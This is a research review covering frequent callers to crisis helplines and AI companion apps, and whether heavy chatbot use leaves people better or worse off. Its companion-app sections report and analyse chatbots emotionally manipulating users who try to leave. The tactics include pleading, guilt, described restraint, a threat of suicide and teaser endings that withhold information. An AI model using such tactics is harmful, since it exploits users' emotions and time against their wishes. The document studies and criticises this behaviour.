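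### Are frequent callers more often suicidal?

LifeLine International says frequent callers are more likely to be suicidal than other callers. The Australian call records seem to support this strongly, since Lifeline's staff flagged suicide as a safety issue for 75.4 percent of frequent callers, compared with 22.0 percent of all callers.

However, Spittal and colleagues counted a person as having a suicide flag if any of their calls had one, so people who rang more often had more chances to be flagged. Suicide was the focus of 7.9 percent of calls. If every call independently had that chance of producing a flag, someone who rang 20 times would have about an 81 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.921^20), even if they were no more suicidal than a one-time caller. The study's regression found that people with a suicide flag had 4.6 times the odds of being frequent callers, but it used the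 same flags.

Other research is mixed on whether frequent callers are at higher risk of suicide. Lester and Brockopp (1970), in *Chronic callers to a suicide prevention center*, found them just as likely to be suicidal as the average caller. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking and Profiling Repeated Users Over Time in Text-Based Counseling*, studied 26,910 users of a text service for young people in Hong Kong. Those who came back had a higher suicide risk than those who used it once, and more frequent and intensive use was associated with higher risk. Mishara, Côté and Dargis (2022), in *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers*, conclude that frequent callers are "at least as suicidal" as other callers, which seems right on this evidence. That is reason enough for counsellors to ask the safety questions even when they recognise the caller's voice.

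### What happens on these calls

Mishara and Côté listened to the first and last calls of the month from 105 people who had rung the American Lifeline more than 30 times. Callers generally sounded much the same at the end of a call as at the beginning, though fewer were apprehensive by the end. Their last call of the month was also much like their first. Counsellors expressed no empathy on 47 percent of the calls.

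In a second study, the researchers followed 24 randomly chosen frequent callers through 318 calls over a month. About 63 percent of the callers showed no noticeable change, and three improved markedly. The conversations were hard, and half the callers rejected every suggestion. Most callers appreciated some of their calls, often when the counsellor seemed sincerely interested in what they wanted to talk about.

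Mishara and Côté trace much of the trouble to counsellors treating these calls as crises. The counsellor picks out today's problem, often a minor one, and asks what the caller will do straight after hanging up. That question helped the tired man on his first night, when he had no plan. By the thirtieth call he has answered it many times, and he is still as lonely. The counsellor can use the phases of a crisis call to bring one call to a sensible end, but not to deal with a month of calls.

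Warmer calls seemed to help more, but there were too few of them for the researchers to confirm it statistically.

### Limits, appointments and a familiar voice

One response is to change only how counsellors handle each call. LifeLine International advises them to "contain" the interaction by putting emotional support first, keeping to a single problem and staying within the bounds of crisis support. If the man starts on his marriage, his back and his landlord, the counsellor might ask which is hardest tonight and stay with that one, which gives the call a natural end. But Mishara and Côté complain that counsellors already concentrate on the problem and almost never on the person, so containment could shorten each call without addressing the reason for calling. It probably works best as a way to organise calls within a longer plan.

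Pirkis and colleagues propose such a plan. A frequent caller who opts in gives up his anonymity and gets a dedicated counsellor with extra training. They agree on goals, and on when and for how long he will call. The calls might taper from daily to a few times a week, then weekly, fortnightly and monthly. In an acute crisis he can still ring the ordinary line. The counsellor may also work with his doctor on a shared care plan, which makes better use of the help he already has than another referral would.

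A dedicated counsellor spares the caller from retelling his story every night and can notice when something has changed. But the caller may come to depend on her instead of on the helpline, and he loses the chance to find someone whose approach suits him better. Pirkis and colleagues recognise the risk of dependence and want the service to be intensive but time-limited. Mishara and Côté would let callers keep their favourite helpers where feasible, and they expect some callers to need longer-term support from the helpline.

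A helpline can also phone a frequent caller on a schedule. If a counsellor calls him every Tuesday however he is feeling, he doesn't need a crisis to get her attention. He still needs to be able to call the helpline himself, because he may have a bad day between scheduled calls.

### Does any of this work?

*Therapeutic Management of Chronic Callers to a Suicide Prevention Center* (Barmann, 1980) tested several of these measures together in a small controlled study of 14 frequent callers aged 18 to 63. The centre assigned each caller in the treatment group a specific counsellor, limited every call to an hour and rang the caller once a week. The two groups called about equally often at the start. After seven weeks the treated callers were ringing significantly less than the others, and the trend held at a nine-week follow-up.

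The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count, but 14 people is a small sample, and the study can't show which of the three measures mattered. The callers might have rung less because they felt better, or only because the centre was ringing them.

Lifeline Australia ran a much larger project from April to November 2024. It covered the 874 people who had called from known numbers at least 48 times in 90 days. Nine experienced crisis supporters, who were paid and received extra coaching and supervision, took calls only from this group. They answered 5,413 calls, 3 percent of those the group made, which implies a total of roughly 180,000 calls in eight months.

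The team tried new ways of talking to make calls feel less scripted and save people from retelling their stories. Callers were five times less likely to ring back within ten minutes after speaking to the team than after speaking to other crisis supporters. Someone who redials that soon probably didn't get what they wanted from the call. But the team differed from other staff in experience, coaching and working conditions, so the techniques may explain only part of the difference. The project also offered brief, solution-focused counselling, which didn't suit most of these callers.

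In a trial programme, the team rang selected callers when they were not in crisis and helped them prepare for future crises. Participants' calls to Lifeline fell from an average of 65 in the 30 days before the trial to 30 in a 30-day follow-up period, and their talk time fell from 22 hours to 11. Calls still averaged about 20 minutes, so talk time fell because people rang less often.

Lifeline Australia's staff chose callers they thought suitable for the programme rather than assigning them at random. Those callers also had to accept, so the participants may have been readier to change than the rest of the 874. How often a person calls also rises and falls without intervention. Among the American frequent callers, 45 percent dropped below 30 calls the following month, though sometimes because a centre had limited their calls. If Lifeline's staff picked people during an unusually bad month,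 those people would probably have called less afterwards anyway.

A randomised trial would deal with both problems by offering the programme to a randomly chosen half of the callers who were willing to join. In 2016, Pirkis and colleagues asked for a trial of their own model. They wanted it to measure benefits to callers as well as costs, and to count every call, in case people used the new service on top of the old one.

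### Is fewer calls the right aim?

LifeLine International opposes denying service as a punishment and placing discretionary limits on access, which it considers ineffective and possibly harmful. It wants services to talk openly with callers about their calling patterns, but it also tells managers to set realistic objectives, suited to the people concerned, for reducing frequent use. Mishara, Côté and Dargis reviewed 27 studies and found ten recommendations for managing or helping frequent callers, but almost no data on whether any of them work. They want researchers to establish what benefits the callers before anyone concentrates on reducing calls.

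There are two separate reasons to want fewer calls from frequent callers. The first is fairness to other callers. In 2014 Lifeline answered 83 percent of its crisis calls, and its research foundation commissioned the Pirkis team partly because Lifeline could answer more if frequent callers rang less. This reason holds even if every call helps the frequent caller. The second is that frequent calling may harm the caller by reinforcing a habit or replacing better help. This is plausible, but Mishara, Côté and Dargis are right that researchers have rarely checked whether callers' symptoms or suicide risk improve.

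A helpline short of staff can justify some limits on repeat calls purely out of fairness to other callers, but it shouldn't then tell the repeat caller that the limits are for his own good. A chatbot can talk to many people at once, so its developers have little reason to limit conversations out of fairness to other users. To justify limits, they would need evidence that heavy use leaves the user worse off, which a later section discusses.

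Lifeline Australia's leaders have moved towards seeing repeat calls as valuable in themselves. Its chief executive, Colin Seery, writes that offering connection in a moment of despair is suicide prevention, even though it might not reduce the person's need to call again. Yet Lifeline's project report presents the halving of calls as a success. These views are consistent only if the people who now call less are also doing better.

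### When a helpline restricts a caller

Helen Timson, a disabled campaigner with complex post-traumatic stress disorder, rang Samaritans, the British listening charity, during a crisis after her mother's death. A recording told her that the charity was concerned about how long her number had spent in contact with volunteers over the past 30 days. It asked her to contact a support team that worked office hours on weekdays, and said her calls would otherwise stay restricted for 30 days. "It felt like I'd been put on the naughty step", she told the journalist Ruth Hunt (Hunt, *The Samaritans*).

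Samaritans offered her calls at agreed times. She refused because her needs were unpredictable, and she says she will never ring again. She sounds like what the Australian interviews called a reactive caller, for whom a timetable was a poor fit. We can't tell from one person's story how often this happens, but people are especially likely to reach an automatic limit on hours in a very bad month.

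Samaritans limits callers to 20 hours of talk or 100 calls in any 30 days, according to its page *Why have I been restricted from calling?*. Staff can lift the restriction or agree a plan under which the caller still talks to volunteers. A separate rule bans abusive callers for 90 days. Samaritans says on its website that it sets the limits because it needs to reach as many people as possible. Its support team also told Timson that long or frequent calls may increase dependency, but there is less evidence for that reason.

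Hunt also objected that callers had little way of knowing about the limits, because the charity's website mentioned them only under abusive and threatening behaviour. Samaritans now states both thresholds on its contact page and tells people that calling several times is fine. Callers who know the limits can plan around them, though someone in acute distress may not keep track of the hours.

Some American centres have set much tighter limits. Cahan (2023) reported for ABC News, in *How suicide prevention hotlines struggle with repeat callers*, that the centre answering 988 in Wisconsin limited some frequent callers to 20 minutes a call and others to three calls in a set period. Its manager said that demand left few choices and that boundaries might help callers build their own skills. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Cahan he knew of no evidence that restricting crisis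 services leads to good outcomes, though he accepted that scarcity might force some rationing. Ellen Dayan, who had called a helpline and worked on one, said many of her callers faced waits of months for other care, if anyone would take them at all.

### The rule psychologists follow

Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, isn't likely to benefit from it, or "is being harmed by continued service". They must first, where appropriate, counsel the client about the ending and suggest other providers, unless the client or whoever pays for the therapy makes that impossible. They may also end therapy if the client or someone close to the client threatens them. The association is revising the code, and public comment on the draft closed in March 2025, according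 to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

A psychologist who charges by the session earns more from a client who keeps coming, much as a chatbot company may earn more from a user who keeps typing. The rule requires her to stop in cases where that income would tempt her to continue. It allows any number of sessions as long as the client still needs them and is likely to benefit.

The code doesn't bind helpline volunteers, and a crisis line isn't therapy, but the same test would suit frequent callers better than a count of hours. It is hard to apply on an anonymous line. A psychologist sees the same client for months and can judge whether he is making progress, while the tired man may speak to thirty counsellors in thirty nights, none of whom has spoken to him before.

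## What do companion apps do when a user says goodbye?

Real companion apps behave much like the invented one that answered a goodnight with one more thing to share. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp sent goodbyes to six popular apps and recorded the replies. One reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing."

Most companion apps, unlike helplines, have a financial reason to keep people talking, but that doesn't show how they respond when a user says goodbye. In the Harvard working paper, researchers set out to measure that response.

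### Do people say goodbye to a chatbot?

A chatbot can answer a goodbye only if the user types one, and many people just close the window. De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of conversations for 60 parting expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. In an earlier laboratory study where people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day, the figure was 11.8 percent.

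So most people left without saying goodbye. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, and more than half of the longest ones included one. This is partly because a conversation with more messages has more places where a goodbye could appear. But it also fits the idea that people who have talked for a while start to treat the chatbot as company and feel they should say goodbye. If so, the most involved users also signal most clearly that they are leaving.

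### The audit of six apps

De Freitas and colleagues audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish by holding 200 conversations on each. In each conversation, the user and the chatbot exchanged four pairs of messages, the user sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the chatbot's next reply.

OpenAI's GPT-4o model, not a person, wrote the user's messages, and the goodbye came from a prepared list. The phrase "real farewells" in the paper's abstract is misleading, though the replies did come from the real apps.

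Two of the researchers then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The examples below are replies from the apps, except the last, which is invented because the paper's text doesn't quote one.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34.2% |
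| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out: something good is coming | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Restraint: the user needs permission to go | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", followed by a refusal | 13.4% |
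| Ignoring the goodbye | The user says she is logging off, and the reply asks what she had for lunch | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies used two tactics at once.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies at 59 percent, followed by Talkie at 57 percent, Replika at 31 percent, Character.ai at 26.5 percent and Chai at 13.5 percent. Flourish produced none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4 percent is the average over the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2 percent. The abstract of the paper's first version gave 43 percent, so older accounts of the study may use that number.

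The coders agreed almost perfectly, so they applied their categories consistently. Another team might still draw the line elsewhere, especially around premature exit. "You're leaving already?" is a fairly natural thing to say after only four exchanges, and a human friend might say it out of politeness. The audit had no human comparison, so it can't show how much of the 37.4 percent goes beyond ordinary manners. But few friends would say that they exist solely for the other person, and grabbing someone by the arm is objectionable even without a human comparison.

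The simulated user had also done nothing to invite these replies. In these short conversations, it had made small talk, shown no distress and built up no history with the character.

### An experiment with 1,161 people

An audit of the apps' replies can't show whether those replies keep people talking, so De Freitas and colleagues built their own chatbot, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and paid people $3 to chat with it for 15 minutes. After exclusions, 1,161 people remained.

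When the time was up, the software asked each participant to send one of three farewells. Jessie's reply depended on which of six groups the participant was in. One group got a plain goodbye that wished them a peaceful day. The other five got one of the tactics from the audit, though the experiment left out ignoring the goodbye. A prominent button for ending the conversation then appeared, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid a small bonus for the extra time but didn't mention it beforehand, so that nobody would stay for the money.

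| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages (mean) | Further seconds (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the plain goodbye, and the curiosity hook kept them longest. The paper's figure for the hook is an increase in messages of up to 14 times the plain-goodbye level. That multiple is large mainly because hardly anyone wrote again after a plain goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook added about three messages and 82 seconds.

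The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies must have caused the difference. It is less certain that manipulation was the reason. The plain goodbye completed the pair of farewells that, in Schegloff and Sacks's account, lets both speakers stop. All the other replies left the pair incomplete, and most invited an answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user wanted a copy of a recipe they had discussed, might also have kept people typing for a while. The experiment didn't test such a question, so it can't show whether people kept typing because the replies were manipulative or because the exchange was unfinished.

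### Why people stayed

After the chat, participants rated the curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, answering three questions about each feeling. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much a reply raised a feeling and how much longer people with more of that feeling stayed when the other feelings were equal. Multiplying the two estimates gives how much of the reply's effect on staying seems to come from that feeling.

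Curiosity partly explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply on how long users stayed and how many messages and words they wrote. After that reply, the user knows there is something she hasn't been told, and the quickest way to find out is to ask. The researchers read some of this group's conversations, and in every one the user had asked something like "Sure what is it?"

Anger, by contrast, was associated with more messages and more words across all five tactics, but not with more time spent chatting. People who felt pushed sent a quick retort and left. One asked Jessie, "Are you threatening me?" A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include these retorts.

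Neither guilt nor enjoyment detectably explained the effect. Guilt may have played little role because people felt they owed little to a chatbot they had met 15 minutes earlier. The enjoyment result matters more here, because if people had stayed for fun, the extra minutes would be much stronger evidence that they liked the product. However, people who are curious about what comes next probably also expect to enjoy it, and when two feelings overlap like this, the analysis can attribute their shared effect to only one of them.

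The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued, 50 for each tactic. In 75.4 percent of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In 42.8 percent, the person was polite about it. For example, when the chatbot Jessie pleaded with one participant, they reassured it that it had been "more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

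These conversations are the best evidence in the paper that users didn't want the extra time, since someone who says twice that she is leaving has made that fairly clear. But nobody asked participants the next day whether they were glad they had stayed, which is the test in the definition of engagement capture.

Habits of conversation may explain more than either curiosity or anger does. People may answer mostly because someone has spoken to them and a reply seems due. In a follow-up experiment that used only the curiosity hook, curiosity accounted for only about six or seven seconds and roughly 0.3 of a message, compared with the 82 seconds and three messages the hook had gained before.

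### Longer chats, and what the tactics cost the company

De Freitas and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment to test whether a chatbot can more easily keep people talking once they have got to know it. They had 1,160 Americans chat with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye. The hook worked again, and equally well after both lengths of chat. This shows that the hook works without a relationship, but ten extra minutes is a weak test of familiarity, and the effect might be different after a year of nightly conversations.

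The last experiment tested whether a chatbot's reply to a goodbye could hurt the company. The 1,137 participants read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, their average rating was 45.6 after a neutral goodbye, 73.8 when the chatbot described grabbing the user, and 70.0 when it pleaded that it needed her. These last two replies also made people more likely to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved a lawsuit.

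The curiosity hook, which kept people longest, had none of these drawbacks. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but their intention to quit (43.0) didn't differ significantly. A company therefore can't rely on complaints or cancellations to reveal a problem with this tactic, and its competitors risk little by copying it.

What people say they would do after reading four lines on an imaginary app may differ from what they do with a companion they have had for months. The same goes for the other experiments, which all involved one paid session with an unfamiliar bot. Participants also said goodbye because the software told them to, not because they were tired or had somewhere to be. A lonely user at midnight might be harder to hold than they were, because she needs to sleep, or easier, because nobody else is awake. (The effects of months of use are the subject of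 the next section.)

### Young adults who dated a chatbot

The evidence on attached users comes from interviews. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could read some of the companions' messages directly.

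Participants said that their companions ended each turn with a follow-up question, and this ordinary habit may be the most important finding. One man told his companion that he felt down, talked about it, and said he felt better. The conversation could have stopped there, but the companion asked whether the feeling was a soft warmth or just relief, and added that it had all the time in the world for him. An audit of farewells would miss questions like this because they come before any goodbye. They also remove the natural pauses in which a person might have decided to go to bed.

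Some partings were harder. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged back in years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. Another woman wanted to leave a Character.ai companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. She told the researchers she was now scared to try such a relationship again.

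A third participant said that when she argued with her companion on an app called BIMOBIMO, it blocked her and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more. This comes closer to engagement capture than most of the other cases, because the company earned money when she was least happy with its product. But this is one user's account, and it doesn't show that anyone planned the arguments.

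Chen and Hiniker conclude that these companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews are better evidence that the companions hold onto users than that anyone designed them to. They recruited people on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, approached some who had already written publicly about their relationships, and let participants choose which chats to share, so they were more likely to hear dramatic stories than dull ones. They also interviewed only 16 people, too few to show how common this behavior is.

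Six of the 16 had their relationship with a general-purpose assistant (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok). One ChatGPT user complained that he was tired of studying, and his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He used his next message to ask what had caused its concern. A safeguard that covers only products sold as companions would not have applied to his conversation.

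### Getting people back after they have left

Most users leave without a goodbye, so a company that wants them back has to reach them outside the chat. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines how five companion apps do this: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The researchers chose them in November 2025 as the most widely used apps that centre on simulated relationships. One researcher followed a script through each app, from signing up to cancelling a paid subscription, and others marked every manipulative design they saw in the recordings.

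Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and all three had levels that measured the user's relationship with a character. Linky and Paradot also gave users currency for switching on notifications. Linky then sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to change at least four settings on two screens to turn them off. HiWaifu showed a pop-up suggesting similar characters to talk to each time the user closed a chat.

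The researchers also told each app's character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character answered, "Wait, please don't go!", and said it would miss the user deeply. Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats, and Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful, but the character walked away. Paradot sent no text, only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

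As Rauh and colleagues point out, these are single replies, so they can't show how often any app does this. They do show the behaviour on three apps that the Harvard audit hadn't covered, and without a simulated user. The reason for leaving was also different, since cancelling ends the payments, while somebody who says goodnight will probably be back tomorrow. A company may reasonably ask a departing customer why, through a salesperson or an exit survey. Nomi's character instead asked her to stay for its own sake, although it doesn't spend evenings alone.

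### Teasers in general-purpose assistants

A general-purpose assistant has less reason to plead with users to stay, but it can use the curiosity hook without seeming needy. In March 2026, users complained that ChatGPT kept ending its answers with teasers. OpenAI then announced an update to its GPT-5.3 Instant model to reduce them, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. The release notes listed phrases that users should see less often, including "you'll never believe" and "if you want". Some Reddit users said the teasers had made them stop using ChatGPT.

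OpenAI launched GPT‑5.3 Instant on 3 March with a promise of smoother conversation. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) lists "unnecessary dead ends" among the things the model reduced. OpenAI probably meant refusals and stray warnings. But the end of an answer is also where a user stops reading and gets on with her day, and a model that goes too far in avoiding dead ends could easily start to avoid those endings as well.

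The two phrases deserve different treatment. Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain. If the reply gives the method and ends with "If you want, I can also explain how to treat silk", she knows what is on offer and can ignore it. If it ends instead by mentioning one mistake that ruins most carpets, without naming it, she has to send another message to get part of the answer she already asked for. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for unwanted behaviour in chatbots, makes the same distinction by counting withholding information "that could be given at once" as an engagement hook.

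Even a plain offer can become a nuisance when it follows every answer. A user who asks one question and leaves can skip the offer in a second, but a constant invitation to continue may matter more to someone who finds it hard to stop. It is unclear how common either kind of ending is in ordinary use, so we can't tell from the complaints whether most users mind.

In a conversation about suicide, an offer to keep talking may be what the person needs. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) studied chats in which a user with suicidal thoughts refuses to contact anyone else. According to its instructions for classifying replies, almost every model offers to continue the conversation. The study records this offer separately from whether the reply approves of the user confiding only in the chatbot. The distinction is sensible because a crisis counsellor would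 also stay with such a caller while trying to involve a relative or doctor.

### Designed, learned or copied from fiction?

A clinging reply could have at least three causes. The developers might have written instructions telling the chatbot to keep users talking. They might have trained it on signals from users, such as ratings or conversation length, and so rewarded clinging without explicitly asking for it. Or the model might be imitating its training text, which includes many scenes of lovers begging each other not to leave. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine which explanation is right, and they add that designers may not know how common the behaviour is.

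The features outside the chat are almost certainly deliberate. HiWaifu shows a pop-up when a user closes a conversation, and Linky rewards users for switching on notifications. The wording of a companion's farewell is harder to trace to a design decision, because a language model writes a new one each time.

Some of this behavior clearly comes from fiction. The reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm describes an action, as people do when they write role-play stories together. Another user created the Character.ai companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. Linky has a category called "Yandere", a term from Japanese comics and animation for a character whose love turns obsessive and violent. In such cases the company may not have written the lines, but it chose to offer the characters.

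The way the apps make money doesn't by itself explain their different rates. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, yet their rates were 59, 57 and 13.5 percent. User-made characters don't fully explain the differences either, since Replika offers a single companion and still had a higher rate than Character.ai. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras, shows that a companion app can do without such replies. It had none in 200 cases, so its true rate is probably below about 1.5 percent. But Flourish also differs from the others in its purpose, its instructions and perhaps its underlying model, so we can't tell which of these differences explains its result.

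There is some evidence of what a model could learn from training on user behaviour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. People who are falling in love with a chatbot would talk to it longer anyway, so the romantic messages needn't be the cause. Even so, a company that rewarded its model for long conversations might make the model more romantic.

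The two tables above show that premature exit and emotional neglect were the most common tactics in the audit and the weakest in the experiment. The curiosity hook was by far the strongest, but it made up only 15.5 percent of the manipulative replies. If the apps had learned their farewells by being rewarded for keeping people in the chat, they would probably favour the tactics that work best. Their farewells therefore look more like they were borrowed from romantic drama than carefully optimised. However, the experiment tested one sentence per tactic on strangers, and pleading may work much better on someone who has been attached to the character for a year.

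ChatGPT's teasers more plausibly came from training on what users responded to, because they resemble the tactic that worked best in the experiment and appeared in a product that doesn't normally act as a romantic partner. They could still be imitation, since "you'll never believe" is typical of clickbait headlines, which are common on the web.

Better tests are available. An outsider could send several hundred goodbyes to a calm character and a jealous one on the same app. If the jealous character clung more, fiction would be the more likely source. A developer could run the same goodbyes through its model with and without the app's written instructions to see how much the instructions contribute to the clinging. Comparing saved versions of the model from before and after training on user data would show how much that training contributes. The company's records could also show whether anyone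 had compared how long users stayed after different farewells.

Whether the behavior comes from a written instruction or from training would matter mostly for fixing it, since an instruction takes minutes to delete but a trained habit may take another round of training to remove. It matters less to the user, who loses the same half hour of sleep either way. Once a company has read an audit like this one, it can no longer claim not to know how its chatbot responds to goodbyes, wherever the behavior came from.

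## Does heavy chatbot use leave people better or worse off?

A companion app does little harm if it keeps someone up for half an hour once. The larger worry is about people who talk to a chatbot most days for months. People who argue about such use often confuse three questions: whether a chat comforts someone at the time, whether months of chatting leave them better off, and whether heavy use causes harm or follows from loneliness. A chatbot could relieve a man's loneliness every evening and still leave him as lonely in June as he was in January. Heavy users could also be lonelier than other people only because lonely people use chatbots more.

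### Comfort at the time

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence of benefit. The researchers paid people to spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing, and measured their loneliness before and after. The average loneliness score fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to the AI companion, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and the average rose from 41.2 to 46.1 among those who did nothing.

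The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the AI companion and 46 to a person. The researchers also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing one confusing question, though the results held when they included those people. The human partner was another paid participant, so the chatbot did about as well as a stranger, but the experiment didn't compare it with a friend.

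In a second experiment, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. If they went quiet for two minutes, it checked in with something like "Are you still there?" De Freitas and colleagues report that the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the week. But much of that evidence compares how people felt just before and just after a chat. Someone can feel better after every chat and still be no less lonely at the end of the week.

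A chatbot conversation that makes the next hour easier for someone alone at midnight still does some good, even if it changes nothing by the following month. But these experiments did not test for lasting benefit, so a developer who cited them as proof of it would be overclaiming.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 adults had to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it.

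The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, which made nine groups. Someone with personal topics might ask ChatGPT to help them reflect on what they were grateful for, while someone with non-personal topics might discuss how historical events shaped modern technology.

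The trial measured loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence. Problematic use means excessive, compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs so much that a person is distressed without it or loses other support. The questionnaire covered how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot and how much they felt they needed it.

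None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Older accounts of the trial may differ because the March 2025 version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported several effects, but the later version replaces those findings. In the March version, voice seemed better than text at low levels of use, and personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier.

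The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants also used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, far less than someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot.

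*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Daily chats with a companion therefore don't become a habit for everyone, but people assigned to chat with one may respond differently from people who seek one out.

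### Why the heavier users' results don't prove harm

In the ChatGPT trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more were consistently lonelier, spent less time with others, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, whichever group they were in. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how much they used the chatbot, so this finding does not establish that the extra use caused the worse outcomes.

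But the researchers randomised only the type of chatbot and the topic. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. Suppose a woman's partner leaves her in the second week. By the fourth week she is lonelier, sees fewer people and talks to ChatGPT for longer because her evenings are empty. Her results would fit the pattern even if the conversations were helping her. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for what happened afterwards.

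The trial offers a weak test of whether the extra minutes caused the harm. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. If extra minutes were harmful in themselves, the voice group should have been worse off, but the researchers detected no significant difference. However, the groups differed by less than two minutes a day, and talking aloud may have had benefits that offset any harm.

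Following people for longer can help show whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection.

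In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says it is intuitive that loneliness would lead people to use chatbots, but that the possibility of chatbot use making people lonelier is more surprising and important. Both could be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use could keep increasing each other. But the evidence that chatbots worsen loneliness depends on which questionnaire researchers use, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. Researchers face the same problem with frequent callers to helplines.

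### A small group of emotional users

Alongside the trial, OpenAI analysed how people used ChatGPT in ordinary life. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company surveyed some users and used automated classifiers to look for signs of empathy, affection or support in nearly 40 million interactions. The vast majority of conversations contained none of these signs.

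OpenAI also looked at heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, defined as the 1,000 people who sent the most messages through it on any given day. Even among them, only a small group had emotional exchanges in a large share of their conversations. People in that group were significantly more likely to agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend."

The classifiers make mistakes, and a company has an interest in finding that worrying use is rare. OpenAI also points out that effects on these users may disappear in averages because so few people use ChatGPT this way. If heavy emotional use lowered the well-being of 2 percent of users by half a standard deviation, a serious loss, the average across all users would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations (0.02 × 0.5), far too little for a trial of a thousand people to detect. Rare use can still involve many people, since one in a thousand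 of ChatGPT's weekly users would be more than a million people.

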